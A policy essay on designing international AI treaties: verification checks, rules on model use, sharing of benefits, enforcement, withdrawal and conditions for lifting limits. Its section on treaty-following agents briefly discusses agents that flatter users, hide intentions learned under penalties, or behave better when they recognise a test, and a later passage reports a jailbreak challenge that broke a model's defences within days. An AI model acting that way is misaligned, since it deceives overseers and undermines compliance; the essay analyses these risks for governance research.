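Comparing the Biological Weapons Convention with the IAEA is partly unfair, because biological laboratories are small and do much the same work whether their purpose is medical or military. But AI could become similarly hard to inspect. A site with 10,000 chips is about as conspicuous as a nuclear plant, but one with 100 is as hard to identify as a biological laboratory. If falling costs let smaller sites train dangerous models, a treaty that began with inspections like the IAEA's could end up with the convention's problems. After the IAEA's failures,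 states were at least able to strengthen its powers, because the agency already existed.

### What was ready in December 2026

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. In December 2026, outsiders could already verify and audit simple limits, but more detailed rules depended on equipment that engineers had only partly tested or had not yet built.

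| Check | What it exposes | Ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | Prices, customers, failure rates | Yes |
| Visits, serial numbers and cameras | Layout and location of sites | Yes, with enough inspectors |
| Chips that report their location | Rough position | No; chips need better protection |
| Switching chips off | Almost nothing | Yes, at great cost |
| Current sensors | How busy the chips are | Laboratory test on one chip |
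| Limits on connections | Very little | Probably soon |
| Fingerprints and repeated work | Very little, if the sealed computer is secure | Design only |
| Satellites | What rivals can already see | Yes, above about 10 MW |
| Electricity records | Energy use of industry | Yes, if power companies cooperate |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the person knows | Yes, where people can speak safely |

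Only a few groups are working on the missing equipment. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the field as a small group of engineers. Kimpson's chip was in a machine hosted by Amodo, which makes verification tools. Amodo is also asking governments and companies which claims matter most to them. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their network device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. That is a tiny fraction of the price of a data centre, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

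A demonstration would still be far from a system that two hostile governments could trust. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on for existing chips in under two years. In June 2026, however, Cankaya and colleagues still listed such hardware among proposed solutions. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to examine the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues find that some available methods are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries need more research and testing.

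A treaty that took effect immediately would have to be crude. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a pause on training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. David is not an expert, but the current state of verification equipment supports this view. Better tools would let the data centres switch back on for permitted work and make a treaty much cheaper to keep.

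Governments can begin checking compliance before those tools are ready. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with legal powers that let inspectors close its gaps quickly once the political will exists. For AI, that could mean a chip registry and regular visits now, and a standing right to install sensors and network devices once they work. If the first treaty omits that right, inspectors will have to negotiate for it later with the states they inspect.

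## Rules for using the systems and sharing the benefits

Inspectors can find out what AI a state has built by counting chips and checking training runs, but these checks don't show how the state uses it. The same model can help design a vaccine or a cyberattack, so a treaty that lets anyone build advanced AI, including a joint project, needs rules on who may use it and for what. Countries that promise not to build it will also want something in return.

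### Who decides what a model may do

Forethought's draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions such as when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what limits to set on its "model spec", the document describing the values and behaviour that developers train it to follow. The founders could require, for example, that the AI be loyal to no single country or person.

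The list of major decisions does not include which uses to forbid. If the founders wanted to ban customers from using the systems to design weapons, they could put the ban in the model spec, where changing it would probably take a two-thirds vote, or in the project's terms of service, which the United States could presumably change alone. Developers can train a model to refuse requests that the spec forbids, though imperfectly, while terms of service only let the project cut off customers it catches breaking them.

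Releasing the weights would undo both kinds of ban, because anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing, usually for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The draft's preamble defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal or realistically alter into an unsafe one. A model that is dangerous without its safeguards could not meet that definition after a release. The draft requires the same majority for releasing weights as for offering a model online. Releasing weights should require a larger majority, because a release is permanent, while the project can stop offering a model online at any time.

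### Checking how people use a model

The use of a finished model is much harder to monitor than its training. Use involves billions of small tasks on the same kinds of chips, and a forbidden request needs no more electricity than a permitted one. Scher and Thiergart limited their review of verification to AI development and mentioned rules on using autonomous weapons as a separate subject for agreements.

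Random checks work well for finding falsified training records but are much less effective for finding requests that break the rules. If one request in a million broke the rules, 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about three million checks for a 95% chance. Software could scan every request instead, but it would then have access to every military plan and trade secret that users typed in.

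A joint project could police its ordinary customers fairly well, because it would run the model on its own machines and could read their requests. It would have much less control over a government that hosted the machines, and none over someone who had stolen the weights.

Some breaches are also easier to notice than others. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) point out in *Treaty-Following AI* that a country will soon notice if a promised payment or transfer of technology fails to arrive. The victim of a forbidden cyberattack will notice the attack but may be unable to prove whose AI carried it out. If a state promised not to use AI to automate AI research on its own networks, others might not discover a breach for a long time. That is a strong reason to keep limits on training as well, since automated research is one of the uses a treaty against superintelligence most needs to prevent.

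### Humans in military decisions

On 20 November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America (November 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two countries had already agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News (2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

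Without a text, it is unclear what "involved" means. It could mean that a person approves each target, or only that a person switches on a weapon that then chooses its own targets. An officer who approves 360 AI-selected targets an hour is involved in every decision but has only ten seconds for each. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower and clearer rule, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it. That rule has no inspectors either.

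Inspections would be difficult under any wording. A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that doesn't may differ only in a software setting, which soldiers could change after the inspectors left. Compliance would therefore depend mostly on each side's interest. Both governments have an interest in not letting a machine start a nuclear war. They have less interest in keeping a human in control of a drone, because the enemy can jam its link to the operator and waiting for approval may lose a battle.

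Talks on a written treaty are taking place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than ten years. Their review conference ended on 21 November, the day after Bessent spoke, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, since all 128 parties had to agree. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The United States therefore helped block a binding rule on autonomous weapons while it was announcing a related understanding about human involvement.

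The conference gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the law professor Andreas Ziegler (2026) was less positive in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. A finished draft would be progress, but a single government could still stop it from becoming law.

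Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts enough supporters for a treaty outside the convention, though according to JURIST, the 98 include states that are only open to negotiating one. Governments agreed such treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might not bind the countries best able to build them.

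Even with those countries, it would cover only a small part of what an AGI could do for an army. A general could still use AI to plan a campaign, break into networks or invent new weapons, as long as a person gave the order to attack. Forethought's draft has no specific rule on military use by members, although one of its aims is to prevent "destructive or destabilising applications" of AI. If one founder wanted the project's model for its defence ministry, the others would have to argue that handing it over was a deployment decision, or rely on limits already in the model spec.

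### The Council of Europe's convention

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies only one binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its members drafted the convention with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Australia, according to Bird & Bird's *UK signs first legally-binding international treaty governing the safe use of AI*. Ten parties, including the EU, Britain and the United States, signed it on 5 September 2024. According to LexBlog, it takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

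The Council of Europe's AI convention covers public authorities and private companies that act for them. According to the article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), states must identify, prevent and reduce the risks of an AI system throughout its life, tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and provide effective remedies when it violates their rights. They must also address the risks from other private companies, but may choose between applying the convention's duties to them and using other measures.

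The convention's exemptions matter more for AGI. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government using an AGI to decide welfare claims would have to let people challenge the results, but it could train the same system in secret and use it to plan a war without breaching the convention. Enzai's *The World's First Multilateral AI Treaty* adds that China, India and Russia did not sign.

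*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* therefore finds that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention took on no duty aimed at general-purpose models by signing. States could add one later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes framework conventions as treaties that regulate in two steps, usually with general duties first and detailed protocols later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer set no limits on chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. A protocol on frontier AI would be harder to agree on because it would have to cover the security work that governments insisted on exempting.

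### AI agents that obey treaties

Because it is so hard for outsiders to check how the systems are used, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose building the rules into AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A treaty-following agent would do what its government asked unless that meant breaking a particular treaty.

Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about AI agents that are loyal to their government but have no respect for law. Such an agent might break a treaty without being ordered to, because it judged that this would help its government. Other states could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach, and might assume it had. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, but an agent trained only to be loyal probably would not. In experiments they cite, machines were much more likely than people to comply with requests to cheat.

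One version of a treaty-following agent would work through four steps:

1. Before accepting a task or taking an action, the agent looks for parts of the treaty that might forbid it.
2. It considers the plausible meanings of each part. If the text is unclear, it may consult other international law or the rulings of a tribunal named in the treaty.
3. It estimates the chance that the action would breach the treaty and compares this with a level of risk that the states have accepted.
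4. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative.

Suppose a treaty forbids cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, and a general tells an agent to shut down a power station that supplies both a naval base and a town. The agent might estimate a 40% chance that this is illegal and refuse because the limit is 5%. The limit needs to be set with care, because an agent could take a thousand actions that each had a 4% chance of breaching the treaty. Each action would be under the limit, but if the agent's estimates were right, about forty of them would be breaches.

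The agent's estimates may also be biased. Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so the agent might assume, without evidence, that the town had backup generators. American and Chinese agents could then each read the same clause in their own government's favour. They could also disagree because they relied on versions of the treaty in different languages, or because national courts interpret treaties differently.

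Reading the agent's reasoning may not settle the matter. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that AI models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but had not used it in their own answers. The models had relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups, instead of evidence of what states do and believe the law requires. Developers can also teach a model to hide bad intentions by penalising it for writing them down. The proposal assumes that an AI can reflect on legal questions and decide to refuse, which *Mind The Gap* (2026) lists as a technical gap.

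An AI agent skilled in legal reasoning might conclude that the treaty did not apply to it, because only states sign treaties and an AI is neither a state nor an official. Maas and Olasunkanmi would close this loophole by naming the agents in the treaty and holding each state responsible for what its agents do. They think making agents legal persons would be a mistake, because it would blur the state's own responsibility.

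The states may not need to know how an agent reasons if they can agree that its answers are acceptable. People assess human judges in much the same way, partly by whether they decide similar cases consistently. The states could test an agent on thousands of imaginary cases and let a tribunal settle disputes. But an agent that got 3,000 random cases right could still be wrong up to 0.1% of the time (at 95% confidence), or up to a thousand times in a million decisions. Human officials might do worse. The bigger concern is that an agent may behave better when it recognises a test.

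The proposal would also need more inspection than it first appears to. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope it would reduce the need for intrusive monitoring, but each side would still have to confirm that the other was using treaty-following agents. They could do this on declared machines by comparing digital fingerprints, but a government that wanted to cheat could run an ordinary model on undeclared machines. Treaty-following agents would therefore be most useful against accidents and breaches that nobody ordered, which could still start a crisis.

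### Access, shares or cash

Countries that gave up frontier training would lose a possible source of wealth and power. Forethought proposes compensating them, for as long as they follow the project's rules, with access to the models, a share of the equity, trade in AI products, and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty.

Access could help soonest, because doctors, teachers and companies could use a model as soon as the project released it. The summary of Forethought's plan offers "cheap restricted" access, but the treaty text offers only the ability to buy access, with no limit on the price. The treaty text also covers only the models that the project chooses to open. The project could also switch off access, as the US government did with Fable 5 in June 2026. More than two billion people have no internet connection.

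Equity would gain value as the project grew, so poorer countries would benefit from AGI's success without having to predict its size. But shares pay nothing until the project makes a profit and distributes it. Paying dividends is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could probably decide alone to reinvest all the profits for years.

Cash is easier to check, and governments can spend it on whatever they need, such as support for people who have lost their jobs to AI. But if it came from national budgets, parliaments would have to approve it every year, and only a handful of rich countries meet the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. A fixed amount would also shrink relative to the world economy if AGI caused rapid growth. A fixed percentage of the project's revenue would avoid these problems, and the project could not reduce its payments by reinvesting its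 profits.

### Five percent by country, five percent by population

Forethought's formula for the 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing is:

country's share = 5% ÷ number of countries + 5% × (its population ÷ their total population)

Suppose 180 countries outside the founding group qualify and have 7.4 billion people in total. Fiji has about 930,000 people and India about 1.45 billion.

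- Fiji: 0.0278% + 0.0006% = 0.0284%
- India: 0.0278% + 0.9797% = 1.0075%

If the project paid out $1 trillion in profit in a year, the countries in good standing would receive $100 billion. The table compares Forethought's formula with two simpler ones.

| How the 10% is divided | Fiji | Per Fijian | India | Per Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half by country, half by population | $284 million | $305 | $10.1 billion | $7 |
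| All by population | $12.6 million | $13.50 | $19.6 billion | $13.50 |
| All by country | $556 million | $597 | $556 million | $0.38 |

India would receive about 35 times as much as Fiji, although it has about 1,560 times as many people. The payment would be worth about 5% of Fiji's present economy but only about a quarter of one percent of India's. (The United States would receive $520 billion, or about $1,500 per American, though it would also have paid for its shares.)

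That division is generous to small countries but does little to serve the plan's purpose. Forethought wants outsiders to benefit partly so that they don't steal the model or race to build their own, and it is most concerned about countries that could do so. India, which might one day build a frontier model, would get $7 a person for giving up the attempt, while Fiji, which almost certainly could not build one, would get $305. Dividing 1% equally among countries and 9% by population would raise India's payment to $17.7 billion and still give Fiji $67 million, or $72 a person.

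The draft is also unclear about who shares the 10%. Members receive the benefits of good standing as well as their own, so the nine founders might claim part of the 10%. If they did, India's payment would fall to about $9.2 billion and Fiji's to about $270 million.

### A promise not to attack

Under Forethought's draft, countries in good standing would receive commitments not to use AI "to violate any country's national sovereignty, or to persecute people on its own soil". The promise on sovereignty might matter more than money to a country that feared an AI-equipped neighbour. An invasion would clearly break it, but spying or using AI to influence another country's election might not, and the draft has no definition to settle the question.

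A promise like this is hardest to enforce once one country is far ahead in AI, which is when the others most depend on it. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that countries lagging in AI may expect the leader to abandon its commitments at that point. Ukraine, for example, gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, Britain and the United States promised in 1994 to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

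Treaty-following agents could make the promise stronger if the founders trained every model to refuse to help with an attack. Maas and Olasunkanmi think such agents might make some commitments, including benefit sharing, nearly irrevocable. That seems too optimistic, because whoever controls the next training run can leave the commitment out. A country that gives up its own AI programme should therefore ask for some benefits in advance, such as money or data centres on its own territory, because these would be harder to take back than a promise.

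## Breach, withdrawal and lifting the limits

Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty, and three years later American satellites find an undeclared data centre in western China. The United States could ask for an explanation, demand an inspection, impose sanctions, bomb the site or leave the treaty. Which responses are allowed, and who has to agree to them, depends on clauses the two governments wrote before either was under suspicion.

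### Who decides that a state has cheated

Under the MIRI draft, the United States would send its complaint to China, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the two countries. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply, but Scher and colleagues think even five may be too many. In five days, 100,000 H100s running at half their top 8-bit speed could do 43 times as much training as the draft's cap allows.

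If the United States finds China's explanation unconvincing, it can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. If the Council approves, China would have to open the site within 24 hours. The Council can also order extra monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. But only the United States and China have votes, and the Council acts only by consensus, so China would have to vote for the inspection of its own site and later for the verdict against itself. The two countries can also find any smaller member guilty without the agreement of any other member.

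Taking away the accused state's vote would not help while the Council has two members, since each could then convict the other at will. A panel of experts from neutral countries could instead establish and publish the facts, leaving the response to governments. Publicity would have some effect even on a state that nobody can punish. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that reputation would be the great powers' main reason to keep to a treaty, unless they could switch off one another's AI.

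MacAskill's plan for a joint project leaves enforcement to a two-thirds vote, which the United States might control alone. A non-member that resumed frontier training would lose its good standing and the benefits that come with it. This threat is serious for a country that depends on the project's models, but less so for China, which has its own.

### From questions to airstrikes

The MIRI draft's responses become harsher in steps, most of which have precedents in arms control.

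| Response | Who can start it under the MIRI draft | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Any member | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Challenge inspection | United States and China together | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Extra monitoring | United States and China together | Added inspections in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal |
| Sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans | Any member | UN measures against North Korea |
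| Cyber sabotage | Any member with credible evidence | Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges |
| Seizing or bombing AI hardware | Any member with credible evidence | Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025 |

These precedents show that governments are willing to act, but not that the measures work. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) notes that some countries broke the sanctions on North Korea. Two months after the strikes on Iran, Scher said he did not yet know how effective they had been. The targets were also much weaker than the United States, so none of these cases shows what would happen if one nuclear superpower bombed another's data centres.

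The draft calls sabotage and military force "Protective Actions". A member may use them without the Council's approval if it has credible evidence that somebody is violating the limits by building superintelligence, or is about to. The member should try sanctions and the UN Security Council first unless there is no time. It must also publish what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but it again decides by consensus, so the United States could veto any criticism of an American strike.

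Members promise in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack of this kind. The draft also allows attacks on states outside the agreement, which have made no such promise. It justifies these as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and many governments would deny that a training run is anything like one. Scher and colleagues answer that states would use force in an emergency whatever the treaty said, and that explicit rules make the threat clearer and harder to abuse. The first claim is probably true of the great powers, but the second depends on somebody being able to enforce the rules against them.

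### Deterrence without a treaty

States could threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects even without signing an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. According to *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, they argue that a country with a large lead in AI could dominate its rivals militarily, and that data centres are easier to attack than to defend because they are expensive, exposed and slow to replace. They therefore predict that rivals will sabotage any project that seems about to win, and that a government expecting this will slow down or negotiate.

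The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or corrupting a model's training, and end with the destruction of data centres or chip factories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the threat alone might make states police themselves. The arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and stop it.

Such threats could start the war they are supposed to prevent. A government whose data centres have just been blown up cannot be sure that the attack is over, or that its missiles are not the next target. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there will always be some who don't know about it. An American general who had never heard of MAIM would see the destruction of a data centre in Texas as an attack on the United States, and might retaliate.

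*Against racing to AGI* accepts that this is a drawback but replies that an unrestrained race also makes war more likely. A state that expects its rival to gain permanent military superiority has a reason to attack, even without an announced doctrine. This is fair, but it shows only that both courses are dangerous. A treaty could make deterrence somewhat safer, because each side would know from a numerical cap where the line is. Under MAIM, the line is an aggressive bid for dominance, and a rival may mistake an ordinary commercial training run for one.

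### How much time an attack would buy

Deterrence also depends on how much damage an attack would do. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* models strikes on computing power and finds that they would delay a determined country by roughly one to five years. In the model, no strike in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years.

Destroying even 90% of a country's existing chips made little difference in the model, because so many new ones were on the way. For example, suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and is on course to triple this in a year by adding 200. If an attack leaves it with 10 units but the factories survive, it has 210 a year later. Without the attack, it would have reached 210 after about eight months, so the attack sets it back only about four months.

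Bombing the chip factories gained far more time, but mainly if it happened early, when few governments would be frightened enough to do it. Combining the two kinds of attack kept them effective for longer. The defender could still recover much of the loss by seizing the surviving chips and giving 90% of them to its leading laboratory. An attacker would have to hit several dozen sites in a country with nuclear weapons, which would be harder for China than for the United States.

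The model assumes a country that keeps building as fast as it can. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would know where the chips were and could watch the factories, so a strike might achieve more than it would in the model. But force looks very weak as a way to hold a limit for decades. It might gain a few years for negotiation, but the governments negotiating would have just been at war.

### A threat that nobody may want to carry out

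Two countries could make sabotage easier by leaving their computers exposed to each other. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines how the two countries would enforce this deal. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's computers and expect to lose its own.

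Nuclear deterrence succeeds when both sides hold back, but under this plan the race resumes if both sides hold back after one has cheated. If China caught the United States cheating in 2040, a Chinese leader might well decide to race rather than carry out the threat. Carrying it out would wipe out most of China's own computing power, and probably its factories and robots as well, since the Americans could otherwise rebuild quickly. China would also fall further behind. The plan gives the United States 35% of the world's computing power that year and China 20%, but most of the chips in protected storage are American, so destroying everything else would leave the United States with ten times as much as China.

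The deal's collapse would be worse the longer it had lasted, because the deal pauses improvements in software while the stock of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If an intelligence explosion would have taken a year in 2030, it would take two weeks in 2033 (365 ÷ 5² days) and about fourteen hours in 2040 (365 ÷ 5⁴ days), which is too little time for any council to meet, hear the accused and vote.

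Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detected a breach. That would go against the understanding between Trump and Xi, announced by Bessent in November 2026, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Automatic bombing would also make a false alarm catastrophic. If the system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one in a decade.

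Forethought's other suggestion, that states stop building chips and factories and let software improve slowly, is better because a state that cheated would have fewer chips and factories to use. The MIRI draft has a milder version of the first suggestion's weakness, because it lets states keep their chips and make more under supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state might break out quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry could take a decade or more.

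*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* raises the more basic problem of how to tell that the deal has been broken. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the sign that somebody has started an intelligence explosion might be a report from experts who disagree with one another. The plan has no procedure for settling such a disagreement short of destruction, so each government would be handing its economy to a rival without knowing what might provoke an attack. A member of AI Futures Project replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited proposals for a better one. That may be true once the deal exists, but governments are unlikely to sign it until they know how it would settle disputes.

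### Leaving under the "extraordinary events" clause

A state that no longer wants to obey a treaty can also leave it openly. Most arms control treaties allow this if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It usually has to explain its reasons and give notice, which is three months under the Biological Weapons Convention and a year under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

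A government can invoke the clause for almost any reason. The United States used it in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences for thirty years. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states, which were not parties to it.

North Korea's use of the clause is still in dispute. It gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before the three months ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving after all, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had already served the rest ten years earlier. Many members reject this, and the United States still considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. (Finke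 gives the treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three.)

The legal argument has had little effect on North Korea's behaviour. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions without first settling whether the country was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues cite those sanctions as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but concede that the sanctions failed to stop the weapons programme.

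A treaty could omit a withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members could then generally leave only if all of them agreed, if they had originally intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. The Convention also has a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests that this might apply if a country outside the agreement came close to building better AI than the members had. But the exception covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and people are already writing about this possibility.

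An unwilling state can also stop taking part in a treaty when no clause allows it to. In 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, accusing the United States of breaking the treaty. Russia did not withdraw, but the inspections the treaty was supposed to guarantee did not resume before it expired.

### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke recommends four months' notice. He imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The members need to be free of the limit before that country can overtake them. Companies plan to take at least twelve months to build the largest data centres, which use a gigawatt of power, but the fastest completion of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke uses that figure. Four months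 is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements, so it is fairly short but not unusual.

Finke assumes that members notice the construction at once. If they noticed after two months, the outsider could start training two months before they could. They might tolerate this if, as Finke also assumes, the United States is about seven months ahead of its nearest competitor. The figure would need to change if companies learned to build faster, or if the treaty's limit were so low that a small site could reach it. He adds that good chip monitoring could give members earlier warning.

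The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice to protect everyone else from the departing state, rather than to protect that state, as Finke's notice period does. During the year, the departing state must hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It can still face Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty that goes this far.

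A small country might accept those terms, since refusing could mean sanctions or worse. Neither the United States nor China would give up its chip industry to leave, and nobody could force them to. Either would more likely stay in the treaty and cheat, or leave without following the procedure. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that let each superpower permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Licences would be better than bombs because governments could renew them after a false alarm, but the secure chips they need do not exist yet.

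Four months' notice is probably too short if the withdrawing state is a superpower. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run a thousand times MIRI's cap within four months of leaving, so the other members would have about eight months between the notice and the finished model. Finke would include a withdrawal clause only because an outsider might catch up, and would omit it if every country able to build frontier AI had joined.

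### Deciding when the danger has passed

Finke surveyed nine treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none sets conditions for ending it entirely. Some have an expiry date, and nearly all have rules for how a single member can leave. Omitting conditions for ending the treaty is reasonable for a ban on biological weapons, which nobody expects to need later. But most supporters of limits on AI want advanced AI eventually, so they have to decide when it would be safe to build.

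Finke calls a condition that loosens the limits a relaxation condition. The treaty would not have to end all at once, because members could raise the compute cap in steps. He judges possible conditions by four tests:

- **Accuracy:** the condition is met only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer.
- **Verifiability:** all members can tell whether it has been met.
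- **Sovereignty:** members keep enough control to leave or change course if their view of the risks changes.
- **Precedent:** earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. They fear it far less than that today, but without such fear they would be unlikely to sign such a treaty.

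| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

A fixed term is easy to check, but its end date has no connection with whether AI has become safe. Companies that expected the limits to lapse would spend the last year buying chips and preparing enormous training runs. They would also know when to lobby to let them expire.

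Progress in safety rates highest for accuracy, but somebody has to measure it. One method is to rely on expert consensus. Members could ask an appointed council how likely human extinction would be over the next 25 years with and without the limits, and lift them once the difference was small. (Under Finke's text, the agreement would end when the limits are reducing the risk substantially, which is presumably a mistake.) A government might still reject the council's answer if it cared more about mass unemployment than extinction, or if it was more willing than the council to take risks. Whoever chose the experts would also have considerable influence over the result.

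Technical milestones would leave less to judgment. The most demanding is a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, which many AI developers treat as out of reach. Another is an account of every concept a model uses to produce its answers, but researchers have not agreed on how to tell when it is complete.

A third milestone is resistance to misuse. Finke describes a test that shows how misleading a pass can be. Anthropic researchers paid people to try to get harmful answers from a protected model. After 3,000 hours, nobody had found a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. If a treaty had required only the first result, members would have loosened the limits while the defence could still be broken.

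A record without accidents is also weak evidence that lifting the limits is safe, because models under the cap may be safe while more powerful ones are not. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. The creation of a global AI project would be an easier condition to verify, and it would connect the treaty with the joint laboratories that other plans propose. But the project would still have to decide when to build more powerful models. Any country whose membership was required could also keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

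### Five years to write the conditions

Finke concludes that nobody yet knows enough to write good conditions for loosening the limits. He recommends an agreement that limits AI for five years while a new organisation works out those conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The members would then vote on them. If they could not agree, they could extend the limits for two years or let the agreement end.

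Finke's proposal is modelled on the 1985 ozone convention, which committed states to research first and left restrictions to a later protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI improves too fast to leave unrestricted during the research. States would accept restrictions first and agree on the conditions for lifting them later.

The agreement's weakness is that it would lapse unless every member agreed to extend it, so any one state could end the limits by refusing. Finke assumes that the members are China and the NATO countries, 33 in all. If each had an independent 2% chance of refusing, there would be a 49% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.98³³). He suggests that the treaty could let a smaller group of members decide instead. Another solution would be for a failed vote to raise the cap by a small fixed amount, which would partly satisfy impatient governments without removing the limits.

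### Whether the MIRI draft has an exit

The MIRI draft, by contrast, lasts indefinitely, and its limits stay until both the United States and China agree to change them. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the limits. Researchers should have a record, over several years, of solving problems in making AI do what people intend, and should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and a cautious global project should also be in place. But the draft's articles on revision and duration include none of these conditions and require only a review conference every three years.

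Critics who would rather let AI improve slowly under supervision say this is not an exit plan. Defenders of the draft reply that the Council can raise the cap whenever someone makes a convincing case that a larger model would be safe, and that people with years more evidence will judge this better than today's negotiators could. Finke likewise advises leaving the conditions until later, although he would set a deadline.

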